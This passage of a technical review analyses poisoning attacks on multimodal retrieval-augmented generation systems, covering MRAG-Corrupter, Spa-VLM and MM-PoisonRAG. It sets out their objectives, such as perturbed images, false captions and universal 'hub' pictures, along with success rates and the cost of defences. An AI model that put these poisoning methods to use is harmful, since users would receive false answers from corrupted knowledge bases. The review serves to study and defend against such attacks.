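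On InfoSeek, the eight models gave the target answer 98% of the time on average with mismatched pairs and 90% with matched ones. Averages this high can't be explained by one unusually vulnerable model. They are weaker evidence that the attack works across different questions, because the tests used only 50 questions on each collection.

This paper measures retrieval success by precision, the share of retrieved pairs that are poisoned. With five poisoned pairs injected and three pairs retrieved, the generator could easily receive only false evidence, as in PoisonedRAG.

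Both variants outperformed the existing attacks that Liu and colleagues used as baselines. These were fairly easy to beat because they were designed for other systems; according to the paper, nobody had yet attacked multimodal RAG. An attack that optimises only the text is at a disadvantage when the search combines text and images, because it doesn't control how well the image matches the query. The result supports attacking through both the image and the text of an entry, but it can't show how this attack compares with later ones that do the same.

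The DSPrompt team's test is a better check on the matched variant because the variant's designers had no part in it. It also used InfoSeek, with 50 queries and five poisoned images for each. Without a defence, a poisoned pair ranked first for every query, but the generator gave the target answer only 60% of the time. In 30% of cases, its answer matched the one it gave before the poisoning.

The attack therefore remained fully effective at retrieval but not at generation. Several differences in the set-up might explain the gap from 90%. The DSPrompt team used open-weight generators and gave them the text of the retrieved entries, cut to 300 characters each, without the pictures. The team also instructed the generator to reply "insufficient context" if none of the entries was relevant. With that option, a generator may decline to use a false passage even when it is given little else.

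The same team provides some evidence that matching the picture to the text works as intended. They adapted RoCLIP, a method that re-matches pictures with the texts that fit them best, to re-rank retrieved entries. This reduced the matched variant's answer success only from 60% to 58%.

### What the success depends on

Copying the user's question into the poisoned text helps the attack considerably. When Liu and colleagues left the question out, retrieval success fell to 75% for the mismatched variant and 42% for the matched variant. The poisoned pairs had filled all three retrieval places, but without the question they filled an average of 2.25 and 1.26, respectively.

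The way the retriever combines pictures and text suggests why the matched variant lost more. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRP*, a later study of a different attack, use the same InfoSeek collection and the same kind of retriever, and describe its fused embedding as the sum of the image embedding and the text embedding. Comparing a query with an entry therefore produces four terms:

h(x, t) · h(I, T) = f(x) · f(I) + g(t) · g(T) + f(x) · g(T) + g(t) · f(I)

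These are the four comparisons in the score that Chen and colleagues use for InfoSeek, but with equal weights. Dividing by the lengths of the two sums gives the cosine similarity. Copying the photograph maximizes the first term, and copying the question raises the second.

In an invented example, the two mixed terms are 0.25 each and all single embeddings have length 1, so the divisor is 2.5. A genuine entry with an image similarity of 0.80 and a text similarity of 0.60 scores (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 2.5 = 0.76. The false text has a similarity of 0.90 if the question is copied into it and 0.60 if not, and a generated picture has an image similarity of 0.60 before any perturbation.

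| Poisoned pair | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| User's own photograph | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Generated picture, before perturbation | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Removing the question lowers both pairs' scores by 0.12. The pair with the user's photograph still scores above the genuine entry's 0.76, while the other falls below it and needs the perturbation to make up the difference. The bound ε limits how much the perturbation can raise the score. The margins vary across 50 real queries, which would produce partial losses like the ones Liu and colleagues measured.

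The attack also requires the system to retrieve few enough entries. When the system retrieves more entries than the attacker injected, some of them must be genuine. With five poisoned pairs and ten retrieved entries, retrieval success cannot exceed 50%, however well each pair ranks. This limit explains part of the decline, but the matched variant's answer success also weakens sharply under these conditions.

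One possible reason is that the generator can now compare entries. In the mismatched variant, the false text comes with the photograph the user sent, so its entry looks the most relevant to the question. In the matched variant, the false text comes with a picture of something else, perturbed to mislead the retriever but not the generator, and a genuine entry beside it may show the right subject. If this explanation is right, retrieving more entries is a simple partial defence against matched pairs, although each extra entry slows the system and can make its answers less accurate when no attack is under way.

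The attack depends mainly on control over the text. On InfoSeek, a picture alone can seldom convey the false answer, because 801 of the 1,000 questions that Ju and colleagues sampled ask for something a picture doesn't show, such as the year a building was constructed. They also tested attacks in which the attacker can copy the query photograph or choose a related one, but the system writes its own caption for every new image. These attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time, even though any wrong answer counted as a success, not just the target answer. Ju and colleagues counted a wrong answer only if the clean system had answered correctly and the model could not answer without retrieval.

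Liang and colleagues point out that false text also has a limited effect in systems that use captions only to find images and then pass the images alone to the generator. A false passage can affect the ranking, but the generator never reads it.

People write Wikipedia's text, so a false passage could in principle enter a collection built from it, along with a picture, and the generator normally receives that text as input. But a collection with one entry per subject, such as OVEN, would not include five entries about the same church. It would be easier to add five such entries to a collection that accepts image-text pairs from the open web.

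### Defences and what they cost

Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of defence and concluded that each had limited effect or came with a significant trade-off.

Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before the search, so the copy of the question in the poisoned text no longer matches it exactly. This takes only one extra call to a language model. But a good paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and retrievers place sentences with similar meanings close together, so the poisoned text matches only slightly less well. Paraphrasing also leaves the photograph unchanged, so the image match raises the poisoned pair's ranking as much as before.

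Duplicate removal works much better against the mismatched variant, whose five pairs all contain the same photograph. The system keeps only one of these pairs, and retrieval success falls from 100% to 33%. This drop may overstate the strength of the defence. A single pair can fill at most one of the three retrieved places, so the remaining pair still reached the top three for essentially every query. Whether the user gets a false answer then depends on how the generator handles one false entry alongside two others.

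Removing duplicates can also harm a clean collection. If a knowledge base splits an article into several passages and attaches the same picture to each, a filter that compares only pictures would delete genuine passages. A filter that checks for exact copies will miss images that differ in a few pixels, including separately perturbed images in matched pairs, even if they started from the same picture.

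The team also compared three retrieval structures, because a system might resist the attack by combining pictures and text differently. The mismatched pair is hard to stop this way because it contains the user's photograph and question, so it scores well whether the system compares pictures, text or both. Giving either half less weight also affects legitimate searches. When Ju and colleagues gave pictures less weight in tests of their own attack, the attack succeeded less often, but the retriever also missed much more of the genuine evidence.

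Image purification targets the matched variant by removing perturbations from stored images before the system computes their embeddings. In Liu and colleagues' test, this took about 23 hours on four A100 data-centre graphics processors. Accuracy on clean data fell from 82% to 70%, because purification also removes detail that the retriever or the generator uses. An operator would lose this accuracy even without an attack. The mismatched variant contains no perturbation, so purification does not remove its main advantage.

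The processing time is less of an obstacle than the loss of accuracy. An operator could purify a collection once and then purify only new images as they arrive, but the lost accuracy would affect every user for as long as the purified images stayed in use.

### The exact query and the perfect starting point

The reported success rates are for an attacker who has the user's exact photograph and knows the exact wording of the question. The mismatched variant stores that photograph in the knowledge base, and the matched variant uses the embedding of the whole query as the target for its perturbation.

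Predicting the question's wording is the less serious problem for the attacker. A popular question has a limited number of natural phrasings, and the paraphrasing test in effect shows what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong one. If paraphrasing is a weak defence, a slightly wrong guess should not ruin the attack.

Knowing the photograph in advance is a much stronger assumption, though it could hold when many people ask about the same file, such as a news picture spreading online. If a visitor asks about their own picture of a church, an attacker could use another photograph of the same church instead. With the invented values above, an image similarity of 0.85 instead of 1.00 would still give the poisoned pair a score of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for the genuine entry. But real photographs may be less alike than that, and a perturbation tuned to one photograph may not work as well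 for another. The 98% and 90% are therefore best read as rates for an attacker who has correctly anticipated the query.

Before the attack, the retriever also found the genuine evidence for all of the target queries. This is unusual for InfoSeek, where Chen and colleagues' retriever identified the right subject only 22.2% of the time. Retrievers have improved since then, but even one that finds the right evidence nine times in ten would succeed on all of 50 randomly chosen queries only about once in 200 attempts. The target queries were probably easier than average, whether or not anyone selected them for that reason.

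Accuracy on clean data supports the same conclusion. Without poison, Liu and colleagues' system answered 82% of questions correctly in one experiment and 94% in another. Ju and colleagues ran 1,000 queries on the same collection, with the same type of retriever and four smaller generators. Their average accuracy was 32% or 41%, depending on whether fixed rules or a language model judged the answers. The smaller generators must explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

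Testing with perfect retrieval may understate how well the attack works elsewhere. A poisoned pair had to outrank genuine evidence on every query, which is harder than outranking irrelevant entries, so it might be retrieved more easily on ordinary questions. When the system retrieves more entries than the attacker injected, the extra entries would also correct the generator less often on those questions.

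Perfect retrieval does make the attack look more damaging. If a system answers 94% of questions correctly and an attack makes it give the target answer almost every time, nearly all of its users lose a correct answer. If the system answers only 40% correctly, at most 40% of users lose a correct answer to the same attack, and the rest would have received a wrong answer anyway.

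## Spa-VLM: attacking a system that searches Wikipedia by picture

In May 2025, Yu and colleagues presented Spa-VLM, an attack that needs only other pictures from the same category as the user's photograph, whereas MRAG-Corrupter needs the photograph itself. Spa-VLM targets a system that finds Wikipedia entries by picture, ranks their text by relevance to the question, and gives the best passage to a language model. With five poisoned entries per question, the system gave the attacker's target answer 87% of the time on Encyclopedic-VQA, which has 2 million entries, and 83% of the time on InfoSeek, which has 100,000.

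### The pipeline under attack

Yu and colleagues copied the pipeline that Yan and Xie (2024), in *EchoSight*, built for questions about photographs. Its image search uses EVA-CLIP-8B, a large, publicly available relative of CLIP. EchoSight then splits each retrieved article into sections for its reranker, a Q-Former, which turns the photograph and the question into 32 fused embeddings. A section's text similarity is its similarity to the closest of the 32. The final score also carries over the image similarity from the first stage:

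score = α · (image similarity) + (1 − α) · (text similarity), with α = 0.5

Only the highest-scoring section goes to the generator, a language model that never receives the photograph. For the question "Who is the developer of this aircraft?", the generator has to get both the aircraft's identity and its developer from that section.

The image search often fails to retrieve the article containing the right section. It ranked the correct article first for only 13.3% of Encyclopedic-VQA questions and in the top 20 for 48.8%. Reranking those 20 articles put the correct one first for 36.5% of questions. Yan and Xie trained the reranker on articles with similar pictures but the wrong subject, and on irrelevant sections of the right article. The reranker therefore learned to pick out relevant text but was not trained to detect false text.

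The components are still in use. *UniHEAR* (2026) and *Ground Then Rank* (2026) search with EVA-CLIP-8B, and *WikiSeeker* (2026) uses Yan and Xie's trained reranker unchanged.

In this pipeline, the picture has to get the attacker's entry through the image search, where the text has no effect. The text then has to win the reranking and mislead the generator.

### The picture objective

The attacker chooses a category of pictures, such as a rare animal, some questions about it, and a false answer to each. The attacker still has to anticipate the questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relax this requirement in *PoisonedEye* by attacking a whole class of questions.

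Each poisoned picture starts as an ordinary photograph from a different category. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the user asks who developed a Boeing aircraft, and the target answer is the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China. The poisoned text identifies the aircraft in the image as that company's C919. If the stored picture shows a C919, the entry is true and misleads only when the system retrieves it for a photograph of a Boeing.

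A perturbation makes the retriever treat this picture as one from the target category. Since the attacker can't predict the user's photograph, they collect others from the same category and compute their embeddings. A clustering method called k-means sorts these into groups and takes the average of each group. The averages v₁, v₂ and so on stand in for the unknown photograph. If I₀ is the starting picture and δ the perturbation, the attacker maximises

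sim(f(I₀ + δ), vⱼ), with every element of δ between −0.05 and 0.05

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, each colour value can move by about 13 of its 255 levels.

An average can be a better target than any single photograph. Suppose that m photographs of a church have embeddings of length 1, and that any two photographs of this church, including the user's, have a similarity of ρ. The similarity between the user's photograph and the average of the m others is then

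ρ / √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m)

With ρ = 0.64, the user's photograph has a similarity of 0.64 to any other photograph but 0.78 to the average of ten. As m grows, the similarity to the average approaches √ρ, or 0.80. Averaging keeps what the photographs have in common and cancels much of what differs, such as the angle and the light. A disguised picture whose embedding is close enough to the average could therefore outrank the genuine article's photograph of the church.

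Real photographs are less uniform than this. Interior and exterior views of a church may have little in common, which is a reason to use several averages. The limit on δ may also keep the picture's embedding far from its target. Yu and colleagues don't report how many photographs or groups they used, or whether the collected photographs came from the same source as the test photographs. If both sets came from the same source, the average might represent the test photographs better than it would represent photographs from elsewhere.

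### The text objective

The attacker has a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B in the experiments, write a passage of up to 50 words that supports the target answer. The passage also has to score well with the reranker. If T₀ is the first draft and x′ stands for the collected photographs, the attacker minimises

L(T) = −sim(h(x′, t), g(T)) + λ‖g(T) − g(T₀)‖²

The first term rewards similarity to the fused embedding of the photograph and the question. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises distance from the first draft. The attacker then checks the generation condition by giving the passage to a language model as context. If the model doesn't give the target answer, the attacker has the passage rewritten and tries again, up to ten times. On average this took fewer than three calls to the vision-language model per passage.

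The optimisation improves the passage's embedding, but the paper doesn't explain how the attacker turns that embedding back into words. Success was already high when Yu and colleagues allowed only one round, so the passages may rank well mainly because a capable model wrote them to answer the question. PoisonedRAG's false passages also sometimes ranked well without any added text.

### Results and baselines

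| Attack | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures and texts in separate entries | 0% | 0% |
| Text of random characters | 0% | 1% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2% | 1% |
| Prompt injection | 63% | 46% |
| Spa-VLM, system without a reranker | 83% | 83% |
| Spa-VLM, system with a reranker | 87% | 83% |

PoisonedRAG is very effective against text search, but it fails here because the search compares only pictures, so an entry's wording can't help it get retrieved. Yu and colleagues say the text-only attacks fail completely, although their table shows one or two successes per hundred questions.

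A poisoned picture alone also fails. The image search can return its entry, but the generator reads only text, and nothing in the entry's text points to the target answer. Putting the false passage in another entry doesn't help, because the image search never returns that entry. This explains the zeros in the first row.

Those zeros measure only how often the system gave the attacker's target answer. A poisoned picture can still push the right article off the list of retrieved results. When Ju and colleagues tested image-only search on InfoSeek, their perturbed pictures with automatically written captions turned an average of 89.8% of the eligible correct answers into wrong ones. An attacker who controls only the picture can therefore cause a wrong answer without being able to choose what it is.

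The prompt injection result is hard to explain, because an injected instruction is also text and the image search should have stopped it as it stopped PoisonedRAG. The paper reports no retrieval rate for this attack, and the researchers may have put the instruction directly into the generator's prompt. In that case, the 63% would not be comparable with the other rows.

The table also lacks a baseline in which a false passage is attached to an ordinary photograph of the target subject. Such an entry might pass the image search without any perturbation, although a reviewer could notice that the picture and text disagree. The gap between 2% and 87% shows that the attacker needs a picture close to the user's, but not how much the perturbation improves on an unaltered photograph.

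The study's large sample is a strength. According to the supplement, Yu and colleagues drew 200 questions from each collection and repeated this ten times without reusing any, for a total of 2,000. If that total is per collection and the questions are independent, the margin of error for an 83% success rate is about 1.6 percentage points either way, compared with about 8 points for a 90% rate on 50 questions, as in MRAG-Corrupter. Questions about the same category are not fully independent, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

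The two collections overlap. InfoSeek's creators did not release their knowledge base, so Yu and colleagues used a substitute that Yan and Xie had made by filtering 100,000 entries from the Encyclopedic-VQA collection. The attack did no worse on the Encyclopedic-VQA collection, which is 20 times larger. This agrees with PoisonedRAG's result on the larger Wikipedia copy.

Yu and colleagues don't report how often the system answered the target questions correctly before the attack. In Yan and Xie's tests, EchoSight was right 41.8% of the time on Encyclopedic-VQA and 31.3% on InfoSeek. If the target questions were typical, the clean system would have answered many of them wrongly anyway, and the poisoned system gave the attacker's answer at least twice as often as the clean system gave the right one.

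### Retrieving more entries

As in PoisonedRAG, the attacker plants as many entries as the system retrieves, five by default, which can leave the reranker with no genuine entries to promote. Even when genuine entries are present, a passage written to answer the user's question has an advantage over an article whose sections cover many other topics. This may be why the attack did slightly better with the reranker on Encyclopedic-VQA.

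Retrieving more entries guarantees some genuine competition. The researchers tried this with two image encoders:

| Entries retrieved | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 85% |
| 10 | 78% | 85% |
| 15 | 65% | 69% |
| 20 | 65% | 68% |
| 50 | 65% | 65% |

The paper doesn't specify which collection these figures come from, but the 83% matches the main result on InfoSeek. Yan and Xie ran EchoSight with 20 entries for their own final results, so 65% is a better estimate of that setup's vulnerability than 83%.

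Part of the fall probably comes from questions where the right article was just outside the first five. On InfoSeek, Yan and Xie's image search included the right article among the first five entries for 67.1% of questions and among the first 20 for 77.9%. But a genuine section also has to win the reranking. With α at 0.5, it beats a poisoned section only if

(genuine text similarity − poisoned text similarity) > (poisoned image similarity − genuine image similarity)

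Entries far down the image ranking have the most to make up on the right-hand side, so they seldom win. This would explain why increasing the list from 15 entries to 50 made no difference with EVA-CLIP. Searches without poisoning show a similar pattern. When Yan and Xie increased the list from 20 entries to 50 on Encyclopedic-VQA, the right article ranked first for only slightly more questions, 38.3% instead of 36.5%. This explanation assumes that Yu and colleagues kept the image half of the reranking score, which their formula leaves out.

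In text-only systems, extra retrieved passages dilute the false text. The success of *RefineRAG* (2026), an attack on text retrieval, peaked at five retrieved passages and declined gradually up to ten. EchoSight, by contrast, passes only the top-ranked section to the generator, so a genuine entry either replaces the false text completely or has no effect.

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of sections that the reranker returned, from 1 to 20. The attack's success rate didn't change, because the system used only the top section in every case. These trials therefore don't show whether a generator that read several sections would resist the attack.

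Retrieving 20 entries instead of five leads to more correct answers on clean data and fewer successful attacks. Retrieving more than 20 takes longer and helps little. On one A100 graphics processor, Yan and Xie's retrieval and reranking took 1.2 seconds per question with 20 entries and 2.7 seconds with 50, while the attack's success rate with EVA-CLIP stayed at 65%.

### Preprocessing, paraphrasing and duplicate filtering

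Yu and colleagues tested three defences, none of which helped much.

| Defence | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 83% |
| Random resizing and padding of the user's image | 88% | 86% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 83% | 85% |
| Removing identical texts | 87% | 83% |

The preprocessing test altered the wrong image to assess this defense. Random resizing and padding can disrupt a perturbation, but the researchers applied them only to the user's photograph, while the perturbation is in the stored pictures. They avoided processing the whole knowledge base because of the computation required and the possible loss of retrieval accuracy. Their test is closer to a measure of whether the attack still works when the user's photograph changes slightly, and the attacker's use of averages prepares for such changes.

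Simple processing of the stored pictures might do more. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) altered a few pixels of a blank image until its embedding matched a chosen text or group of pictures. Compressing, cropping, blurring or resizing these images made them much less effective. Resizing or compressing each picture as it arrives would take far less time than the 23-hour purification that Liu and colleagues tested. But Yu and colleagues' perturbation spreads small changes across a whole photograph, so it may survive such processing better than a few altered pixels.

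Paraphrasing could have only a limited effect because the image search doesn't use the question. A reworded question can change the reranking, but if poisoned entries fill all five places, every candidate is still false. Paraphrasing had slightly more effect against PoisonedRAG, where the question determines what the system retrieves. In Zou and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, it reduced the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 87%.

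The duplicate filter removed only texts that matched exactly. It removed nothing because the vision-language model words each passage differently. This result is little evidence of how well filters for similar passages or pictures would work. Several pictures tuned towards the same average might have unusually similar embeddings, which a filter could check for.

### What the attacker needs to know

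Yu and colleagues assume white-box access, which is realistic for a copy of EchoSight because anyone can download EVA-CLIP-8B and the reranker that Yan and Xie trained. A company that trained its own encoder would be harder to attack. In Ju and colleagues' experiments, pictures perturbed for one retriever reached the top three results in another for only 3% of queries. Those tests used a search that weighs pictures and text equally, so the rate could differ in a search by picture alone. But Gupta and colleagues also found weak transfer, even between two versions of CLIP.

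Spa-VLM's similar success with EVA-CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP doesn't contradict this, since the attacker presumably tuned the pictures for each encoder separately. But keeping an encoder's parameters secret may not stop an attacker who can obtain many similarity scores from it. Gupta and colleagues needed only those scores, which they requested up to 50,000 times per target.

The paper is less clear about access to the generator. It lists only the retriever and reranker as known to the attacker, but the attacker also tests each passage on a language model. If that model is the victim's own generator, the attacker must be able to query it too. The attacker must also get five picture-and-text entries into the collection. To support this assumption, Yu and colleagues cite the 6.5% estimate, which covers edits to Wikipedia's text but not its pictures.

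The generators were small models, Mistral 7B for Encyclopedic-VQA and an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model for InfoSeek. A larger model might not help much if it is also given only the retrieved section. When Yan and Xie gave several models the same sections from Encyclopedic-VQA, GPT-4 answered 44.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 41.8% for Mistral. *UniHEAR* reran EchoSight with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and measured 41.1%. These results are on clean data, so they don't test whether a model rejects false claims, and a stronger model may do so when its training data covers the subject well.

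Giving the generator the user's photograph could matter more than using a larger model. A text-only generator cannot detect that a passage about the C919 doesn't match a picture of a Boeing. A capable vision-language model might, but Yu and colleagues did not test a generator that took the photograph as input.

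## MM-PoisonRAG: one false entry for one question, or for every question

Spa-VLM's attacker has to prepare for a photograph that the user has not yet taken. In many other systems, the user only types a question, and the system looks for stored pictures that match it. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked a system of this kind in two ways. Their local attack plants a false picture and caption to change the answer to one question. Their global attack plants a picture that the system retrieves for nearly any question, so that it stops giving useful answers. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and the final version (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

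### Typed questions and stored pictures

The pipeline comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker*. It uses text-to-image search, so CLIP compares the embedding of the question, g(t), directly with that of each stored picture, f(Iᵢ). Captions have no effect at this stage. They matter to the reranker, a vision-language model that reads the question, one picture and its caption, and judges whether the picture is relevant. The system doesn't use the model's written reply. It takes the raw scores a and b that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first word, and converts them into a probability:

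p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If a is 2 higher than b, p is about 0.88. The entries with the highest p go to the generator. In the original design, CLIP passes 20 pictures to the reranker. The reranker keeps one for MultimodalQA, because each image question there depends on one picture, and two for WebQA, because each image question there depends on one or two.

A typed question is easier to anticipate than a photograph, but the attacker's picture now has to resemble a sentence.

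### The local attack

The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer. A language model writes a caption that supports the wrong answer, and a text-to-image model generates a matching picture. For example, if the question asks for the colour of a certain church's dome, which is gold, and the target answer is blue, the planted entry would show the church with a blue dome and describe it that way in the caption. The picture should rank well because it shows the right subject, and the caption should then lead the reranker to keep the entry and the generator to give the wrong answer.

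This version requires no knowledge of the system. Its weak point is the generated image. Liang and colleagues point out that a text-to-image model asked for a blue-chinned sapphire, a species of hummingbird, may produce a generic blue bird. That image could rank below a real photograph of the species.

An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can compensate with a perturbation. If I₀ is the generated picture and δ the perturbation, the attacker maximises

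sim(g(t), f(I₀ + δ)), with δ kept small

The pixel-by-pixel adjustment works as in MRAG-Corrupter's matched variant, except that the target is the embedding of the question alone. The caption doesn't change.

### The gap between pictures and text

In the global attack, one picture can resemble both a question about a church and one about a hummingbird because CLIP places image and text embeddings in two completely separate regions of their shared space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) demonstrated this separation, which researchers call the modality gap. Training brings a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, but the two remain some distance apart.

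Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured the distances in ImageBind, a relative of CLIP that also handles sound.

| What they compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A random text with other texts | 0.219 |
| A random picture with other pictures | 0.292 |
| A random picture with texts | 0.014 |
| A picture with its own correct caption | 0.311 |
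| A picture perturbed towards the centre of the texts, with texts | 0.392 |

The last two rows show why the attack works. Even the correct image has a similarity of only 0.311 to its caption, because the gap separates them. A perturbed image that crosses the gap can be more similar than that to unrelated texts.

A little algebra shows why one picture can serve so many texts. Let q₁ to qₙ be the embeddings of n questions, each of length 1, and let μ be their average. For a picture whose embedding v also has length 1, the average similarity to the questions is

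(1/n) Σⱼ v · qⱼ = v · μ = ‖μ‖ cos(v, μ)

The attacker can therefore point v towards μ instead of dealing with the questions one at a time. The highest possible average similarity is ‖μ‖, which for large n is close to the square root of the average similarity between two questions. For ImageBind's texts, that gives √0.219, or about 0.47, and the measured value was 0.454. The perturbed picture's average of 0.392 is 86% of the measured maximum, so its cosine similarity to the centre was about 0.86. If texts pointed in all directions, ‖μ‖ would be near zero and no picture could match them all.

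A hub is an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues searched 5,000 pictures with 25,000 captions, and the strongest naturally occurring hub ranked first for 102 captions. A picture they perturbed using 100 randomly chosen captions ranked first for more than 21,000, or 85%. With half the permitted perturbation, it still ranked first for 63%. Each caption described its own picture, but a question often names a subject without describing it, so the genuine picture probably has a smaller lead over a hub when users ask questions.

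Search by picture is much less vulnerable. When the same researchers searched bird photographs using other bird photographs as queries, an ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries, though it reached the top ten for 88%. They suggest that the hub's similarity to queries is high enough to beat genuine pictures across modalities, but not within a single modality, where everything is already fairly close together.

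Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. *Mind the Gap* traced it to the two encoders, which put their outputs in different narrow cones before any training, and found that training preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed this and other suspected causes in a simulation and still found a gap, so it attributes the gap to the training method, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews the later work and concludes that a mechanistic explanation is still missing.

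An encoder with a smaller gap might be harder to attack in this way. The 2026 review describes a training penalty that narrows the gap and also improves image classification, but *Mind the Gap* found that widening the gap can sometimes improve performance too. None of these studies tested whether a narrower gap stops hubs.

### The global attack

Ha and colleagues turn this weakness against a complete RAG system. With access to the retriever, the attacker adjusts a picture I to maximise its average similarity to all the questions:

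(1/n) Σⱼ sim(g(tⱼ), f(I))

As written, the sum covers the questions the system will receive. A real attacker wouldn't have that list, but a sample may be enough, since using more than 100 captions in the hub experiments improved the result only slightly. The sample does have to resemble the real queries. A hub tuned on descriptions of video clips ranked first for 36% of the picture captions, while one tuned on texts about birds ranked first for 5%.

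Getting the picture retrieved is only part of the job. The reranker might judge it irrelevant, and the generator might ignore it. A single caption can't contain a false answer to every question either. With access to all three components, the attacker therefore aims for a fixed, useless reply y and tunes the picture for every stage at once:

λ₁ (1/n) Σⱼ sim(g(tⱼ), f(I)) + λ₂ (1/n) Σⱼ log p(tⱼ, I, T) + λ₃ (1/n) Σⱼ log P(y | tⱼ, I, T)

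T is the caption, p is the reranker's probability of "Yes", P is the generator's probability of giving the reply y, and the λs set the weight of each part. The logarithms heavily penalise a near-zero probability on any question, which pushes the attacker towards a picture that works on all of them.

The two attacks give four settings:

| Setting | Knows the retriever | Knows the reranker and generator | What the attacker tunes |
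|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no access | No | No | Nothing; the picture and caption only have to be plausible |
| Local, retriever access | Yes | No | Similarity to one question |
| Global, retriever access | Yes | No | Average similarity to all questions |
| Global, full access | Yes | Yes | Retrieval, reranking and the reply |

There is also ground between the local and global attacks, which PoisonedEye occupies by aiming at a whole class of questions.

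### Results of the local attack

Ha and colleagues tested 125 questions from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA. On MultimodalQA, the local attack produced the target answer for up to 46.4% of questions without access to any component and up to 56.8% with access to the retriever's parameters. The abstract reports the second figure as "up to 56%" under restricted access, but 46.4% is the better figure for an outsider, who wouldn't know those parameters.

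These results correspond to 58 of 125 questions without the perturbation and 71 with it, each with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Both settings used the same questions, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between separate samples, but the difference of 13 questions is still a rough measure of what the perturbation adds. Even without it, a generated picture and a false caption were enough for nearly half the questions.

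These rates are well below the 90% and 98% that Liu and colleagues reported for MRAG-Corrupter, but that attack plants five entries per question, while the local attack plants one.

The attack succeeded far less often on WebQA than on MultimodalQA. On MultimodalQA the generator receives only one entry, so if the false one ranks first, no other evidence contradicts it. On WebQA it receives two, and the other is often the genuine entry, so the generator has to choose between a true and a false account or combine them. PoisonedRAG also became less effective when genuine passages appeared alongside the poisoned ones, which suggests that giving the generator a second picture offers some protection. The two collections also contain different kinds of question, so the second entry may not explain the whole difference.

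### The claim of 0% accuracy

According to the abstract, the global attack reduces accuracy to 0% with one poisoned entry. The tables support this for WebQA when the attacker has full access to every component. They don't support it for MultimodalQA, where the system still answered between 2 and 29 of the 125 questions correctly (1.6% to 23.2%), depending on the configuration. These figures come from the paper's table, which doesn't match its discussion of the MultimodalQA results.

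Even 23.2% may be a large drop. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) ran a similar system without poison on 230 MultimodalQA questions. The system used CLIP as the retriever and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, as the generator, and it answered 59.6% correctly. The comparison is only approximate because their question set was larger and their retriever also used captions.

The more serious qualification is that the full-access attack nearly failed on MultimodalQA when Ha and colleagues used different models as reranker and generator. The same image then has to steer two unrelated networks, whereas if one model does both jobs, changes that help with one task may also help with the other. It is unclear whether a more patient attacker could succeed against two models. Operators already have a reason to use separate models, since a reranker runs once for every candidate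 and a small one takes less compute.

Full access is also a demanding assumption, since outsiders don't have the parameters of a commercial generator that runs only on its owner's servers. Shereen and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *One Pic Is All It Takes*: a universal attack without access to the models did not work against systems that retrieve pictures of document pages.

An attack that ruins every answer is also easy to notice. Users would soon complain, and the operator would see in the logs that the same picture was retrieved for every failed answer. Deleting that one entry would repair the system. The local attack could last much longer because it makes only one answer wrong.

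### Other retrievers

The local attack worked on four retrievers without further tuning for each one. The global attack transferred less well. A picture tuned for CLIP lost much more of its effect when the system searched with OpenCLIP, a separately trained open reproduction of CLIP.

The difference makes sense given what each picture contains. The local picture shows the subject of the question, and any competent encoder will place a picture of a church near a question about that church, so the perturbation adds to an existing similarity. The global picture is unrelated to the questions. It depends entirely on pixel changes that move its embedding across the gap in one encoder, and another encoder may respond to those changes quite differently.

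Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested this more widely by tuning a hub on three encoders together and trying it on a fourth.

| Encoder left out | Hub ranked first |
|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer version | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 version | 0.1% |

The first two share the core of their image encoder, so tuning on one was nearly as good as tuning on the other. The remaining two have different designs, and the attack almost completely failed on them. Keeping the encoder secret still doesn't make a system safe, because the researchers note that most real systems use one of a few public encoders, so an attacker can guess. An attacker who can't guess but can submit pictures and see their similarity scores can use those scores instead, but this worked poorly. After 100,000 such requests per picture, hubs came first for at most 5% of queries.

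### Detectors and a defence they did not try

Ha and colleagues also tested whether detectors could find the poisoned entries. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of genuine entries. One that checked whether the caption matched the picture caught 0% of the poisoned entries, and one that combined several signals caught about 10% at best.

A filter that flagged entries at random would catch 5% of the poisoned ones, so the consistency check did worse than chance. This is probably because the attacker makes the caption and picture to fit each other, while the captions in these collections are often little more than the name of an object or place, as Chen, Xu and colleagues observe. A poisoned entry can therefore seem more consistent than a genuine one. The combined detector did only twice as well as chance. In a collection with 100,000 genuine entries and 10 poisoned ones, it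 would flag about 5,000 genuine entries and one poisoned entry.

Paraphrasing the question did not stop the attacks either. The global attack uses an image made to match the average of many questions, so the wording of any one question matters little.

Edemacu and Shokri argue that the perturbations may degrade the pictures enough for forensic software to detect them. Such software might help in three of the four attack settings. The local attack without access uses no perturbation, so the software would have to detect that the picture was generated, and many harmless pictures online are now generated too.

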